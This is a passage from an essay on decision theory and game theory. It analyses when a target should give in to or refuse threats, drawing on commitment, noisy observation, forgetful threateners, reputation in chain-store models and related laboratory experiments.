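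Levinstein and Soares give a useful comparison. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expects a person to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. Under functional decision theory, the person should leave the open box. But suppose she predicts only from eye color, because 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. Her prediction then doesn't depend on how a particular blue-eyed man reasons, so he should take both boxes. The forgetful threatener is like this predictor because he threatens out of habit, without considering what the target will do. He would have made the threat whatever the target's policy for such lapses, so the target should give in.

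But the refuser who gets the blackmail letter also knows that his policy failed to prevent it, and on the same theory he should refuse. The two cases differ in the kind of mistake the other side has made. The blackmailer's mistake is to expect payment from someone who will refuse. If the target pays whenever she makes this mistake, her expectation is correct. Since refusers receive letters only by mistake, the exception would cover every letter and make him a payer. A threatener's lapse of memory doesn't depend on whether the target refuses, so the target can make an exception for it without giving a threatener who remembers any reason to threaten.

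The exception is safe, though, only if the target can tell from something other than the threat that the threatener has forgotten. If he infers it from the threat, on the grounds that nobody who remembered would threaten him, he will give in to every threat. But on Parfit's island the threatener is transparent, so the target can probably see from his face that he has forgotten and isn't pretending. If so, and if the threatener didn't arrange to forget, all four theories lead the target to hand over the coconut.

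Where the target can't see this, the earlier figures give the following answers:

| What the target knows apart from the threat | Causal or evidential | Updateless or functional |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener has forgotten by accident | Give in | Give in |
| He wants a slave and forgets in 1% of periods | Give in | Refuse |
| He only ever wants coconuts and forgets in 1% of periods | Give in | Give in |
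| He only ever wants coconuts and forgets in 0.001% of periods | Give in | Refuse |

Against a threatener who wants a slave, the policy of always refusing is worth having, so the target should follow it even when the threatener forgets the commitment and refusing means death. If the target can instead choose at random whether to refuse, he will probably survive such a lapse. Once Parfit's rescuers have landed, refusing protects only his coconuts, so if the threatener is just as likely to forget, the target should give in even if he can't recognize a lapse.

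The target must leave the threat itself out of his estimate of how often the threatener forgets, but other evidence can change whether he should give in. If the threatener has a fever that makes him forget a fifth of the time, the target should give in until the fever passes, because that rate is far above the 8.3% he could tolerate even if slavery were the alternative.

The threatener's habit causes a difficulty because he acquired it while the target was still giving in. If the target's procedure had always led him to refuse, there would have been no slavery and no habit, and perhaps no demand for the coconut. Schwarz asks more generally whether we may assume that a procedure's other answers stay the same when we suppose that it answers one question differently. If the target may hold his earlier answers fixed, the habit remains and he should hand over the coconut. If they change too, the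 threat depends on his procedure after all, and he may have reason to refuse.

In Parfit's story the hypnotist changed how the target reasons, so his earlier answers came from a different procedure, which favors handing over the coconut. The case would be less clear if he had changed gradually, or had only thought harder about the same problem. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. Depending on how we read the sign, it gives either wrong answers or right answers in a different notation. If there is likewise no fact about whether the target's old and new ways of reasoning are the same procedure, functional decision theory may not settle whether he should die.

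### Who committed first

In Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation*, a baron threatens to reveal a secret unless a countess pays him. If he binds himself first and she knows it, binding herself to refuse is useless, because he will reveal the secret anyway. If she binds herself first and he knows it, he has no reason to threaten her. As long as each learns of the other's commitment before making their own, a threat from the baron shows that the countess had not committed herself. On Parfit's island a threat does not show this, because the threatener may have known of the commitment and forgotten it.

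If the countess and the baron choose policies in the way that updateless decision theory recommends, it is hard to say when either of them commits. The countess's way of reasoning may have settled her response long before she heard of the baron. The order that matters is then the order in which they take each other's responses into account. In Mechanical Blackmail, the target responds last, but the blackmailer predicts his response before she acts, so she is the one who adapts. The baron could also refuse to adapt, and then it is not obvious that either of them went first.

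The islander committed himself to ignoring threats years before the threatener demanded the coconut, and the threatener adapted by leaving him alone. When the threatener forgets the commitment, he stops adapting to it. He makes a threat that he will certainly carry out, without considering how the islander will respond, which puts him in the same position as a baron who committed himself first. By the time he remembers, only the islander can still prevent the explosion.

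## A commitment that is seen imperfectly

In the story of the baron and the countess, each knows for certain whether the other has already committed, but people rarely have such good evidence about each other's commitments. Kyle Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* shows that even a tiny chance of error in the evidence can remove all the benefit of committing first. Economists have disputed how much this matters in practice. For a target of threats, it matters most when the threatener may also forget the commitment.

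### Bagwell's example

A leader and a follower each choose between two moves, S and C. (The letters stand for Stackelberg and Cournot, who each gave their name to a model of competing firms.) Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives Bagwell's payoffs, with the leader's first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

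The follower does best to match the leader's move. The leader gets 1 more from C than from S, whatever the follower plays. When both choose at once, the leader therefore plays C, the follower matches it, and each gets 4. But if the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader can commit to S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 5, which is 1 more than when both choose at once.

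Suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's move, and the signal is right 99% of the time. In an equilibrium, each player correctly expects the other's strategy, and neither can gain by changing only his own.

There is no equilibrium in which the leader always plays S. If there were, the follower would expect S, so she would treat a signal showing C as an error and play S anyway. The leader's move would then have no influence on hers, and he could get 6 instead of 5 by switching to C.

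If the leader always plays C, the follower plays C after either signal. The leader would get 3 instead of 4 by switching to S, so he stays with C. This is the only equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random, and the leader gets the same 4 as when both move at once.

The argument holds even if the signal is wrong only once in a billion times. It fails only if the signal is never wrong, because a signal of C then proves that the leader played C, whatever the follower expected. Kim explains in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals* that with any noise at all, every signal is possible when the leader plays as expected, so no signal can refute the expectation.

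A small cost of seeing the leader's move has the same effect as a small error in seeing it. A follower who is already sure of the move will not pay to see it, and a leader whose move will not be seen plays C. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games the players then get the same payoffs as if the follower could not see the leader's move.

### Equilibria with randomization

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players choose at random. With a 1% error, Bagwell's example has an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99% of the time. A signal of C is then equally likely to come from a real C or from a mistake, so the follower has no reason to prefer either move. She always plays S after a signal of S, and plays C after about 51% of signals of C, which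 is just often enough that the leader gains nothing by playing C instead of S. He gets 4.99 on average, almost as much as with a perfect signal. Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

In a third equilibrium, the leader plays S only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory for choosing among equilibria, and it selects the one closest to full commitment. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, were less sure. Each player would lose by changing his strategy in the equilibrium where both play C, but a player in either of the other two could change his odds without losing anything, so it is less clear what would keep him to them. Oechssler and Schlag modelled populations of players who learn which moves do well and occasionally try others.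 In one large class of models, with a 1% error and more than 100 players, the population spends almost all its time at C when players very rarely try other moves. Only one of the learning processes they studied always led to commitment, and they thought it assumed unrealistically well-informed players.

Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, considers a leader who knows something the follower does not. By Kim's account, commitment regains its value if the leader's choice depends on a private fact, such as a firm's production costs, that doesn't affect the follower's own payoffs. The follower then can't be certain beforehand what the leader will do, so she has a reason to pay attention to the signal. Randomizing helps the leader for the same reason, since his commitment is useful only if the follower thinks he might not have made it.

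Kim would instead relax the rule that the follower must explain away a contrary signal. Suppose an employer expects a certain effort from a worker, and the result matches the effort 9,999 times in 10,000. If the result is poor, under standard theory the employer still believes that the worker made the expected effort and was unlucky. Kim finds it more reasonable to suspect that the worker slacked, and cites experiments in which people departed from the laws of probability after very unlikely events. If people may abandon an expectation when they see something that would be very unlikely if the expectation were correct, committing to S can work again. But commitment isn't guaranteed to work under Kim's rule, because the equilibrium in which both play C also survives.

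### What players did in the laboratory

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students at Humboldt University in Berlin play a similar game for money. If both played S, the leader received 4.80 marks and the follower 2.40. If both played C, the leader received 3.20 and the follower 4.80. A leader who played C when the follower played S received 6.40, and one who played S when the follower played C received 1.60.

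The main experiment had 120 students in three groups of 40, half of them leaders. In one group, followers saw the leader's move. In the other two, each leader wrote his move on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope. He then drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the right move or the wrong one on the outside. The follower had to decide before opening the envelope. The students played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. Another 22 students played ten rounds with a signal that was right 90% of the time.

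| Signal is right | Rounds | Leaders playing S in the first round | Leaders playing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% of the time | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% of the time | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90% of the time | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Leaders facing a noisy signal learned to play S, although in Bagwell's equilibrium they would play C. Followers mostly took the signal at face value, and after a signal of S they played C in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%). Followers who saw the leader actually play S responded with C slightly more often, in 10.4% of cases. Oddly, leaders committed most often with the 99% signal, and Huck and Müller suspect that leaders whose moves were visible switched to C partly out of boredom.

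The experiment is good evidence that experienced players don't reason their way to Bagwell's equilibrium. It is weaker evidence about beginners, since most leaders played C in the first round when the signal was wrong one time in ten. This matters because a person threatened with a bomb is unlikely to have had five practice rounds. The experiment also contains few examples of the event Bagwell's argument depends on, since a leader who had played S appeared to have played C only ten times across all the noisy sessions.

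### A target who could secretly give in

*Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (Adolph and Wolfstetter, 1996) is the published work on noisy commitments that comes closest to the problem of threats. An established firm faces a possible competitor in each of several markets in turn. In each market, the firm loses 1 if it fights a competitor, gets 0 if it lets the competitor in, and gets more than 1 if it has the market to itself. Earlier economists had shown that even a small chance that the firm is one that by nature always fights can keep competitors out of most of the markets. Adolph and Wolfstetter assume instead that a few firms can commit to fighting, and that competitors see a slightly unreliable signal of what the firm has decided.

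Competitors ignore the signal in this model, because a firm that can't commit itself would announce the same plan as one that can. In the last market where a committed firm would fight, the competitor thinks it is probably facing an uncommitted firm, so it enters. The committed firm then has to fight at a loss without deterring anyone later. It would have done better to plan to let this competitor in. This argument rules out any plan to fight, so every competitor enters and no firm fights. Adolph and Wolfstetter did not allow firms to commit to random plans, and they concede that doing so might make commitment effective, as it does in Bagwell's example.

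A similar argument applies to threats, though neither Bagwell nor these later authors make it. Suppose the target privately decides whether to be a threat-ignorer or to comply. The threatener then sees evidence of the decision and chooses whether to threaten. The evidence is wrong with probability e. The target's losses, c and h, are the same as in the basic game, and the threatener always carries out his threat after a refusal. The two meet only once.

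If the threatener is sure that the target is a threat-ignorer, he dismisses any sign of weakness as a false signal and never threatens. The target then loses nothing, whether or not he is still committed. This is still an equilibrium because the target can't gain by secretly becoming compliant, but he has no reason to stay committed either. Bagwell's leader, by contrast, gains 1 by secretly playing C.

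If the threatener has a chance f of forgetting the commitment and threatening anyway, a threat-ignorer loses f × h on average. If he secretly became compliant, he would lose only f × c, because a threatener who remembers would still dismiss the evidence and leave him alone. Since h is larger than c, the target strictly prefers to be compliant, however rarely the threatener forgets. The threatener can work this out, so he can't be sure that the target is a threat-ignorer, and the equilibrium fails. In the only remaining equilibrium without randomization, the target always complies and the threatener always threatens.

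Forgetting alone would not have done this. If the evidence is perfect, the earlier rule still holds, and the target stays committed as long as f × h is less than c. Without randomization, the four cases are:

| | Evidence is never wrong | Evidence is sometimes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener never forgets | Target has good reason to stay committed | Target loses nothing by secretly giving up the commitment |
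| Threatener sometimes forgets | Target stays committed if f × h < c | Target gains by secretly giving it up, so the commitment fails |

In the bottom right-hand case, the commitment fails even if f × h is far below c. If c = 1, h = 1,000 and the threatener forgets once in a million encounters, a target who ignored threats would lose only 0.001 on average, a thousandth of what he loses by always complying. But he would do slightly better by secretly giving up the commitment, and because the threatener expects this, the target ends up losing 1 every time.

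Randomization can again save most of the benefit. Suppose the threatener gains 1 if the target complies and loses 1,000 if he carries out the threat. Suppose also that he forgets the commitment once in 10,000 encounters, and that the evidence misleads him equally often. In one equilibrium, the target is a threat-ignorer 91% of the time. A threatener who remembers never threatens a target who looks like a threat-ignorer, and threatens 11% of those who look compliant. The target loses about 0.11 on average, close to the 0.10 he would lose as a threat-ignorer if the evidence were perfect.

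This equilibrium exists only if ignoring threats would be the better choice against a threatener who believed everything he saw. Such a threatener would threaten a threat-ignorer whenever he forgot the commitment or misread the evidence, so, to a close approximation, (f + e) × h must be less than c. With these losses, he must forget or misread in less than about 0.1% of encounters. Oechssler and Schlag's objection also applies here, because each side is indifferent between the choices it randomizes over, whereas in the equilibrium with constant threats each side would lose by changing its choice.

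### How forgetting differs from a false signal

A threatener who knows that his evidence may be false can weigh it against what he already believes. In Bagwell's argument, he discounts the evidence entirely. When he forgets the commitment, he doesn't weigh anything, and he makes the same threat whether or not the target is still committed.

For this reason, forgetting always counts against the commitment, but evidence that is sometimes wrong can still support it. If the threatener acts on evidence that is right 99% of the time, he threatens 1% of threat-ignorers and 99% of compliant people, which is a strong reason to be a threat-ignorer. A threatener who has forgotten the commitment threatens both groups equally often, and each threat leaves a threat-ignorer worse off than a compliant person by h − c.

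Making the evidence perfect gives the target a reason to stay committed even though the threatener still forgets occasionally, provided f × h is less than c. Preventing the forgetting while the evidence stays noisy only removes his reason to give up the commitment in secret.

### Making the commitment hold again

Huck and Müller attribute to Schelling two conditions for a useful commitment: nobody can undo it, and the other side reliably learns of it. Bagwell's leader can't take back his move, so he meets the first condition, but his commitment still fails. Likewise, if a target makes an irrevocable decision in private, the threatener can't rule out that the decision was to comply. A commitment the threatener has verified is no better if the target can undo it, because the target may have done so since.

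The target therefore needs to do something irreversible and let the threatener verify it. The threatener can then safely dismiss later signs of weakness, because the target no longer has a secret choice to make. Parfit's islander could do this because he was transparent. Someone less transparent might use a machine to handle every demand, as long as the threatener can inspect it and check that nobody can reprogram it.

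The target should show the threatener the proof without waiting to be asked. *The Fragility of Commitment* implies that a threatener who is already sure the target is committed won't check if checking takes even slight effort, and the target may then be tempted not to commit. Parfit's householder took the drug in front of the robber, so the robber couldn't avoid seeing the proof.

If verification is impossible, a target may benefit from the fact that some other targets can't commit. Suppose one target in ten can't commit to ignoring threats, for reasons unrelated to the threatener, and the threatener knows this but not which targets they are. With the same figures as before, someone who looks compliant now has only about a 0.09% chance of refusing, just under the 0.1% that would deter the threatener, so he threatens everyone who looks compliant. A target who secretly gave up his commitment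 would probably be found out and would lose almost 1 on average, compared with 0.2 if he kept it. Maggi's point therefore carries over to threats. If everyone could commit, the threatener would have no reason to believe that someone who looks compliant really is, so a target would lose this reason to stay committed.

Threateners may also simply believe what they see, as Huck and Müller's followers did. Those followers lost 1.60 marks by guessing wrong in either direction, so it made sense for them to act on whichever possibility seemed more likely. But before making a threat, a threatener who stands to gain 1 and lose 1,000 has to be more than 99.9% sure that the target will comply. He will dismiss a sign of weakness much more readily than the followers did, which protects a committed target from false signals but also makes it safer for the target to give up the commitment secretly. If the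 threatener stands to lose only as much as he could gain, the followers' behavior is a better guide to his.

Making the commitment irreversible hurts the target when the threatener forgets it. A target who could secretly abandon the commitment would give in and lose c, whereas one who has made giving in impossible loses h.

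## Repeated threats and short memories

A target who has not committed to ignoring threats may still refuse one, because other people who may be considering threatening him will hear how he responded. Economists have studied this motive with the example of a chain store that faces one new competitor after another. Unlike the man with the coconut, such a target can benefit from refusing, but only if later threateners know about his earlier refusals, and they often know only about recent ones.

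### The chain store paradox

Selten (1978), in *The chain store paradox*, introduced the game that Adolph and Wolfstetter later adapted. Each competitor knows what happened in the earlier markets when it decides whether to enter, and the firm then shares the market or fights by cutting prices. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use these payoffs, with a greater than 1 and b between 0 and 1:

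| What happens in one market | Competitor | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 0 | a |
| Competitor enters, firm gives way | b | 0 |
| Competitor enters, firm fights | b − 1 | −1 |

In the last market, the firm has no later competitors to deter, so it will give way, and the last competitor enters. In the market before that, fighting can't change what happens in the last one, so the firm gives way there too. The argument works back to the first market, so every competitor enters, even though it seems obvious that the firm should fight the first few to scare off the rest. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that, by this argument, the next competitor still expects the firm to give way even if it has fought everyone so far.

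Selten found this conflict between game theory and plausible behavior disturbing, and thought that explaining what people do would require a theory of limited rationality. The argument depends on there being a last market. Milgrom and Roberts show that if the series never ends, the prospect of a fight can keep competitors out in equilibrium, though there are many other equilibria.

### A doubt of one in a thousand

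Kreps and Wilson kept the players rational and the series finite, but made the competitors slightly unsure about the firm. The competitors start with a small probability that the firm gains by fighting and so always fights, and they revise this probability as they watch what it does. An ordinary firm now has a reason to fight, because giving way would prove that it is ordinary.

With n markets left, including the current one, a competitor stays out if the probability that the firm always fights is above bⁿ. If b is 1/2 and ten markets are left, the threshold is 1/1,024. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the firm always fights therefore keeps every competitor out until only nine markets remain.

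Such a small doubt can have this effect because a competitor with b = 1/2 enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most 50%. A true fighter always fights, so if the firm does fight, the probability that it is a true fighter at least doubles, by Bayes' rule. Starting from one in a thousand, ten doublings would take that probability above 1, which is impossible, so only a handful of competitors can ever have reason to enter. They enter near the end, when an ordinary firm has little left to protect.

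Milgrom and Roberts reach much the same result by assuming a different doubt. In their model, competitors suspect that the firm may be following a simple rule, either always to fight or always to share. As these suspicions shrink towards zero, fights become vanishingly rare, but the prospect of one can still deter competitors. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that competitors need not doubt the firm itself. The firm still has a reputation to protect if each competitor knows that it is ordinary but is unsure whether the others know.

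Milgrom and Roberts mention, as a possible real case, shipping lines that used "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals. They also suggest that fierce price wars with Maxwell House may have helped keep Procter and Gamble's Folger's coffee out of New York City.

### What a refusal costs and what it buys

The model applies to threats if each competitor is a threatener who will carry out his threat when the target refuses. The number b is then g / (g + k), the lowest chance of refusal that deters a threatener in the basic game. The target loses h − c more by refusing than by giving in, but avoids losing c for each later threat that the refusal prevents.

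Suppose the target loses 6 by complying and 10 if the threatener carries out the threat, while each threatener stands to gain 1 or lose 1. The target meets a hundred threateners one after another, and each initially thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that he is a threat-ignorer. He is an ordinary person who wants to seem like a threat-ignorer. The first 91 threateners leave him alone. His average total loss is 54, compared with 600 if everyone knew he would give in.

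If someone did make a threat with 50 encounters left, the target would lose 4 more by refusing than by giving in. But giving in would expose him to 40 more threats that he could have prevented, for a total loss of 240. Near the end, he has less to gain from refusing. With nine encounters left, a threatener does make a threat, and the ordinary target refuses about a quarter of the time. After a refusal, the next threatener makes no threat with a probability of two thirds. This saves the target 4 on average, which equals the extra loss from refusing.

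The threateners don't have to believe that the target is a threat-ignorer. At the start they are 99.9% sure that he isn't. What deters them is that he will behave like one while he has enough encounters ahead of him. Nor does it matter whether they are different people, since Kreps and Wilson find the same equilibrium when one competitor returns again and again. How many encounters the target needs to have ahead of him depends on what the threateners stand to lose:

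| Threatener's gain from compliance | His loss from carrying out the threat | Encounters left at which a suspicion of 1 in 1,000 deters him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 or more |
| 1 | 1 | 10 or more |
| 9 | 1 | 66 or more |
| 99 | 1 | 688 or more |

Kreps and Wilson briefly consider a competitor that enters by mistake, and find that the firm would want to fight it. A threatener who forgets the target's reputation makes the same mistake, and the target should refuse him. Parfit could agree that the refusal itself is rational in this case, because it is the best thing the target can do for himself from that moment on, so he doesn't need a hypnotist to make him refuse.

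This reasoning depends on the harm being survivable and not too large. In the example, the harm was less than twice as bad as complying, which is the condition a > 1 applied to threats. For larger harms, Kreps and Wilson's remarks imply that threateners still make no threats early in a long enough series, but the series may have to be very long. If the harm is 1,000 times as bad as complying, a refusal has to prevent about a thousand later threats to be worthwhile. On Parfit's island, the first refusal kills the target, so he can't benefit from it.

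The target may also not know how many encounters lie ahead. Let s be the chance, after each one, that the series ends. He can then expect (1 − s)/s more encounters, and refusing can pay only if h − c is less than c(1 − s)/s, which simplifies to

s < c / h.

This translates a condition that Kreps and Wilson give for firms that care less about later markets. The limit is again c / h, the ratio that earlier set how much forgetting a committed target could tolerate.

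With forgetting included, a reputation saves the target only c − f × h in each later encounter, because he goes on meeting threateners who have forgotten it and refusing them too. Refusing is then worthwhile if

s + (1 − s) × f < c / h.

The chance that the series either ends or brings a forgetful threatener next must be below c / h. If the loss from complying is 1, the harm is 10 and the series has a 4% chance of ending each time, a target who relies on reputation can tolerate forgetting in up to 6.25% of encounters. A target who had bound himself in advance could tolerate 10%, because he would not have to find each refusal worthwhile after hearing the threat.

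### Records that reach back only a little way

So far every threatener has had access to the whole history. *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) studies a market in which newcomers see only the last few periods. An opportunistic firm can then abuse its customers' trust, behave well until the abuse drops off the record, and start again with a clean record. While the abuse is still visible, customers know the firm is opportunistic, yet they gradually come to trust it again. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble. The informed customers benefit from it, while later customers who can't see the abuse lose.

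A target who once gave in might recover in a similar way. As his lapse gets closer to dropping out of the record, he has more to gain from refusing, and a threatener who can still see the lapse may leave him alone.

Some short records prevent this cycle. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, Pei (2024) considers a seller who can customize each buyer's order or save money by shipping standard goods. Each buyer knows only how many of the seller's last K orders were customized, not which ones, and decides whether to keep the whole order or return part of it. As in the chain store example, there is a small chance that the seller is a type that always customizes. Pei proves that a patient seller can do about as well as if he had bound himself to customize every order, even if K is 1.

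The proof depends on the cost of rebuilding a reputation. In Pei's market, good behavior costs more when buyers are suspicious, because returned customized goods are hard to sell to anyone else. A seller willing to pay that price to win back trust would not have given it up when keeping it was cheaper, so he never runs down his reputation and then restores it. A target's losses follow the same pattern, since he loses nothing by being ready to refuse while no one threatens him, but loses h − c per encounter once people do.

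Pei also finds that a longer memory can make things worse for the buyers, because more of them see each offense but each has less reason to punish it. Suppose a buyer returns goods only if she thinks the chance of getting standard ones is above 20%. If buyers remember ten orders and a seller cheats once in every ten, he always has exactly one offense on his record. Each buyer puts the chance that her own order is standard at about 10%, so she keeps it, and the cheating continues indefinitely. If buyers remembered only three orders and the seller cheated once in every three, they would put the chance at a third and return the goods.

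### When peace wipes the record

Every order in Pei's market adds something to the seller's record. A target's record usually grows only when somebody threatens him. If his reputation works, nobody does, and after a while newcomers find no refusals to look at. Pei's result would apply more directly to a target whose readiness to refuse is visible every day, such as the owner of one of Schelling's trucks with the sign about the lock. (Strictly, keeping the sign up would also have to cost a little, since Pei assumes that good behavior is never free.)

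Where only refusals leave a trace, the target has to renew his reputation again and again. Suppose newcomers remember a refusal for the next m encounters, and threaten anyone about whom they remember nothing. The target refuses once, enjoys m quiet encounters, and then faces another threat. He loses h once in every m + 1 encounters, so refusing beats complying if

h / (m + 1) < c.

With a harm of 10 and a cost of complying of 1, the results are:

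| Encounters for which newcomers remember a refusal | Average loss per encounter if the target always refuses | Average loss if he always complies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 1 |

A memory of m encounters is as bad for the target as a threatener who forgets once in every m + 1 encounters. For a harm of 1,000, newcomers would have to remember each refusal for about a thousand encounters. The calculation assumes that newcomers judge the target only by what they can see. A newcomer who understood the target's situation would realize that he had good reason to refuse and rebuild his record, and would leave him alone even without seeing any past refusals.

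*Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) describes the shortest useful record, a single yes or no. Each person has two interactions in a lifetime, and only the partner in the second sees the record of the first. A refusal on such a record could prevent at most one later threat, so refusing would be worthwhile only if h − c were less than c, that is, if the harm were less than twice the loss from complying.

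The harm a target does himself by giving in also depends on how far back newcomers look in his record. If they look only at his latest response, a single refusal is enough to deter them again. If they threaten anyone who has given in at any time in the last m encounters, he must refuse m threats in a row before they leave him alone. With m = 9 and the same losses, he loses 81 more by doing this than by complying each time. The stricter rule gives him a stronger reason never to give in, but makes it almost impossible to recover if he does.

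Sometimes the target controls the record himself. A list of ten refusals is then weak evidence that he ignores threats, because he could have deleted ninety occasions when he gave in. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a firm that can erase its past actions, and whose customers can't tell how much is missing. If the firm lasts long enough, it ends up with little more than the worst payoff its customers can force on it, even when it is very unlikely to be the dishonest kind. For a target, that payoff is what he gets by giving in every time.

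Newcomers may also learn partly from each other. In *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020), they see their predecessors' choices and some private evidence. A reputation can fail in this model because learning slows almost to a stop as the player building the reputation becomes more patient. A threatener is in a similar position if he knows that others made threats but has only a vague idea of how the target responded.

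### News of giving in

The calculation for short memories assumed that newcomers threaten any target they know nothing about. The opposite default, leaving unknown targets alone, can protect people who have never had to refuse anything. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) uses the game from Samin's post, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. In experiments, most people offer 40 to 50%, and about half of responders reject offers below 30%. Nowak and colleagues asked whether rejecting low offers could spread in a population where people copy whoever does well.

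Suppose the sum is 1 and there are only two possible offers, 0.4 and 0.1. Fair players offer 0.4 and reject 0.1. Soft players offer 0.4 but accept 0.1, and greedy players offer 0.1 and accept anything. If proposers know nothing about responders, greedy players eventually take over. As long as everyone offers 0.4, soft players do exactly as well as fair ones, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once there are enough soft players, greedy players prosper by making low offers.

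Now suppose that word sometimes gets around about people who accept low offers, so that a player who would normally offer 0.4 offers them less, by an average of d. Soft players then do worse than fair players, and the drift stops. In a contest between fair and greedy players alone, the fair ones take over if their initial share of the population is above

0.4 − d.

If d is 0.1, they need 30%. In general, according to Nowak and colleagues, the fair players win this contest from more than half of the possible starting points when the high offer is less than 1/2 + d, which is true of any high offer below half the sum. So in this small version of the game, even a slight leak of information lets the fair players win, provided they are not too rare at the start.

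Forgetting makes d smaller. If proposers always remembered who had accepted 0.1, they would offer those people 0.1 again, and d would be 0.3. If they forgot nine times out of ten, d would be 0.03, and fair players would need an initial share of 37%.

In the full game, where offers can be any size, the spread of information matters more. Nowak and colleagues simulated 100 players who each made and received about 50 offers per generation, and averaged the results over 100,000 generations. Players who earned more left more offspring, who inherited nearly the same strategies. A fraction w of the population heard about each accepted deal. A proposer offered his usual amount or the lowest amount he knew the responder had accepted, whichever was smaller, and occasionally tried offering slightly less. When w was zero, both offers and demands fell close to nothing. They rose with w, and approached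 an equal split when enough players heard about each deal.

In this model, proposers hear about acceptances, not refusals. They make their usual offer to a responder they have heard nothing about, so a long period without news doesn't harm him. A proposer who forgets what he has heard treats a soft player as if he were fair. Forgetting still weakens the fair strategy, because it spares people who give in, but it doesn't lead to a costly rejection. The same arrangement would benefit a target of threats if threateners normally approached only people they knew had given in before. A forgetful threatener would then make too few threats instead of too many.

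### Chain stores in the laboratory

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had people play the chain store game in a laboratory. Each firm faced a series of different competitors over eight periods. In any single period, "strong" firms did better by fighting and "weak" ones by giving way. Weak firms often fought every early competitor, as Kreps and Wilson would expect. They did so even in sessions where the experimenters had not included any strong firms. The players may have suspected that some people like to fight, and the 1982 models require no more doubt than that. But the results contradicted several of Kreps and Wilson's more detailed predictions.

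Other experiments give less support to deterrence. In one set, with varying payoffs, numbers of competitors and degrees of anonymity, competitors entered on 459 of 550 occasions, or 83%. Some firms tried to build a reputation for fighting, mostly without success, though more competitors or higher payoffs might have helped them. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) describe a classroom experiment by Capra and colleagues in which established firms only sometimes secured a monopoly. They also think Jung and colleagues simplified the players' choices so much that the results are of little use for understanding real markets.

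If threateners ignored a target's reputation 83% of the time, the rate at which competitors entered, refusing would beat complying only when the harm was less than about 1.2 times the loss from giving in. The figure probably overstates the problem, because it includes competitors who had watched the firm give way and were right to enter. The experiments with the high entry rate also differed in design from those of Jung and colleagues, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from players who failed to consider a reputation and how much from firms that never established one.

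## When both sides commit

The islander goes free only because the threatener, as Parfit remarks, foolishly never threatened to ignore a change in the islander's dispositions. If he had made that threat while the islander was still a slave, the islander would have expected a visit to the hypnotist to end in an explosion, and would not have gone. So a commitment to ignore threats can fail even against a threatener who remembers it, if the threatener has already committed to disregarding it.

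### Who speaks first

A threat-fulfiller normally leaves a threat-ignorer alone because he doesn't make threats he expects to lose from. But if he has already threatened to keep making demands no matter what the target becomes, his next demand is part of carrying out that threat, so he will make it even though it will kill him.

As with the baron and the countess, what matters is who commits first. A target who still gives in to threats will also give in to a threat about what he may become, but a threat-ignorer will ignore it. What happens when the two meet depends on whether the threatener adapts to the target:

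| | Target gives in to threats | Target ignores threats |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener makes only threats he expects to work | Slavery | Peace, until the threatener forgets |
| Threatener makes his demands regardless | Slavery | Explosion |

A threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer can therefore coexist for years. A threatener who makes his demands regardless has an f of 1 in the rule f × h < c. Since h is larger than c, a target who knows he is facing such a threatener should give in. But this rigidity benefits the threatener only if the target learns of it before changing.

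Suppose the two men live at opposite ends of the island, can't see each other and communicate by letter. The threatener's life is worth 1,000 to him without a slave and 1,900 with one. The target's life is worth 100 to him as a slave and 1,000 as a free man. A hypnotist is visiting for one day, and if the threatener does nothing, the target will free himself. The threatener can instead sign a letter that binds him, from the moment he signs, to make his demands no matter what the target becomes. If the letter arrives in time, he keeps his slave. If it arrives late, both men die. He thinks it has a 60% chance of arriving in time, so writing is worth 1,140 to him, compared with 1,000 for doing nothing, and he writes.

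The target has received nothing, but thinks there is a 20% chance that such a letter is on its way. Going to the hypnotist is worth 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 to him and staying a slave is worth 100, so he goes. He should go even if he puts the chance at 89%. The letter arrives an hour after his return. The threatener makes his demand, the target refuses, and the bomb goes off. Each man chose sensibly given what he believed, but their choices led to the outcome both were trying to avoid.

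If the target had been certain that the threatener would write, he should have stayed at home without waiting for the letter. A threatener can therefore benefit from a reputation for committing early, even if his messages arrive slowly.

### Bargainers who commit at the same time

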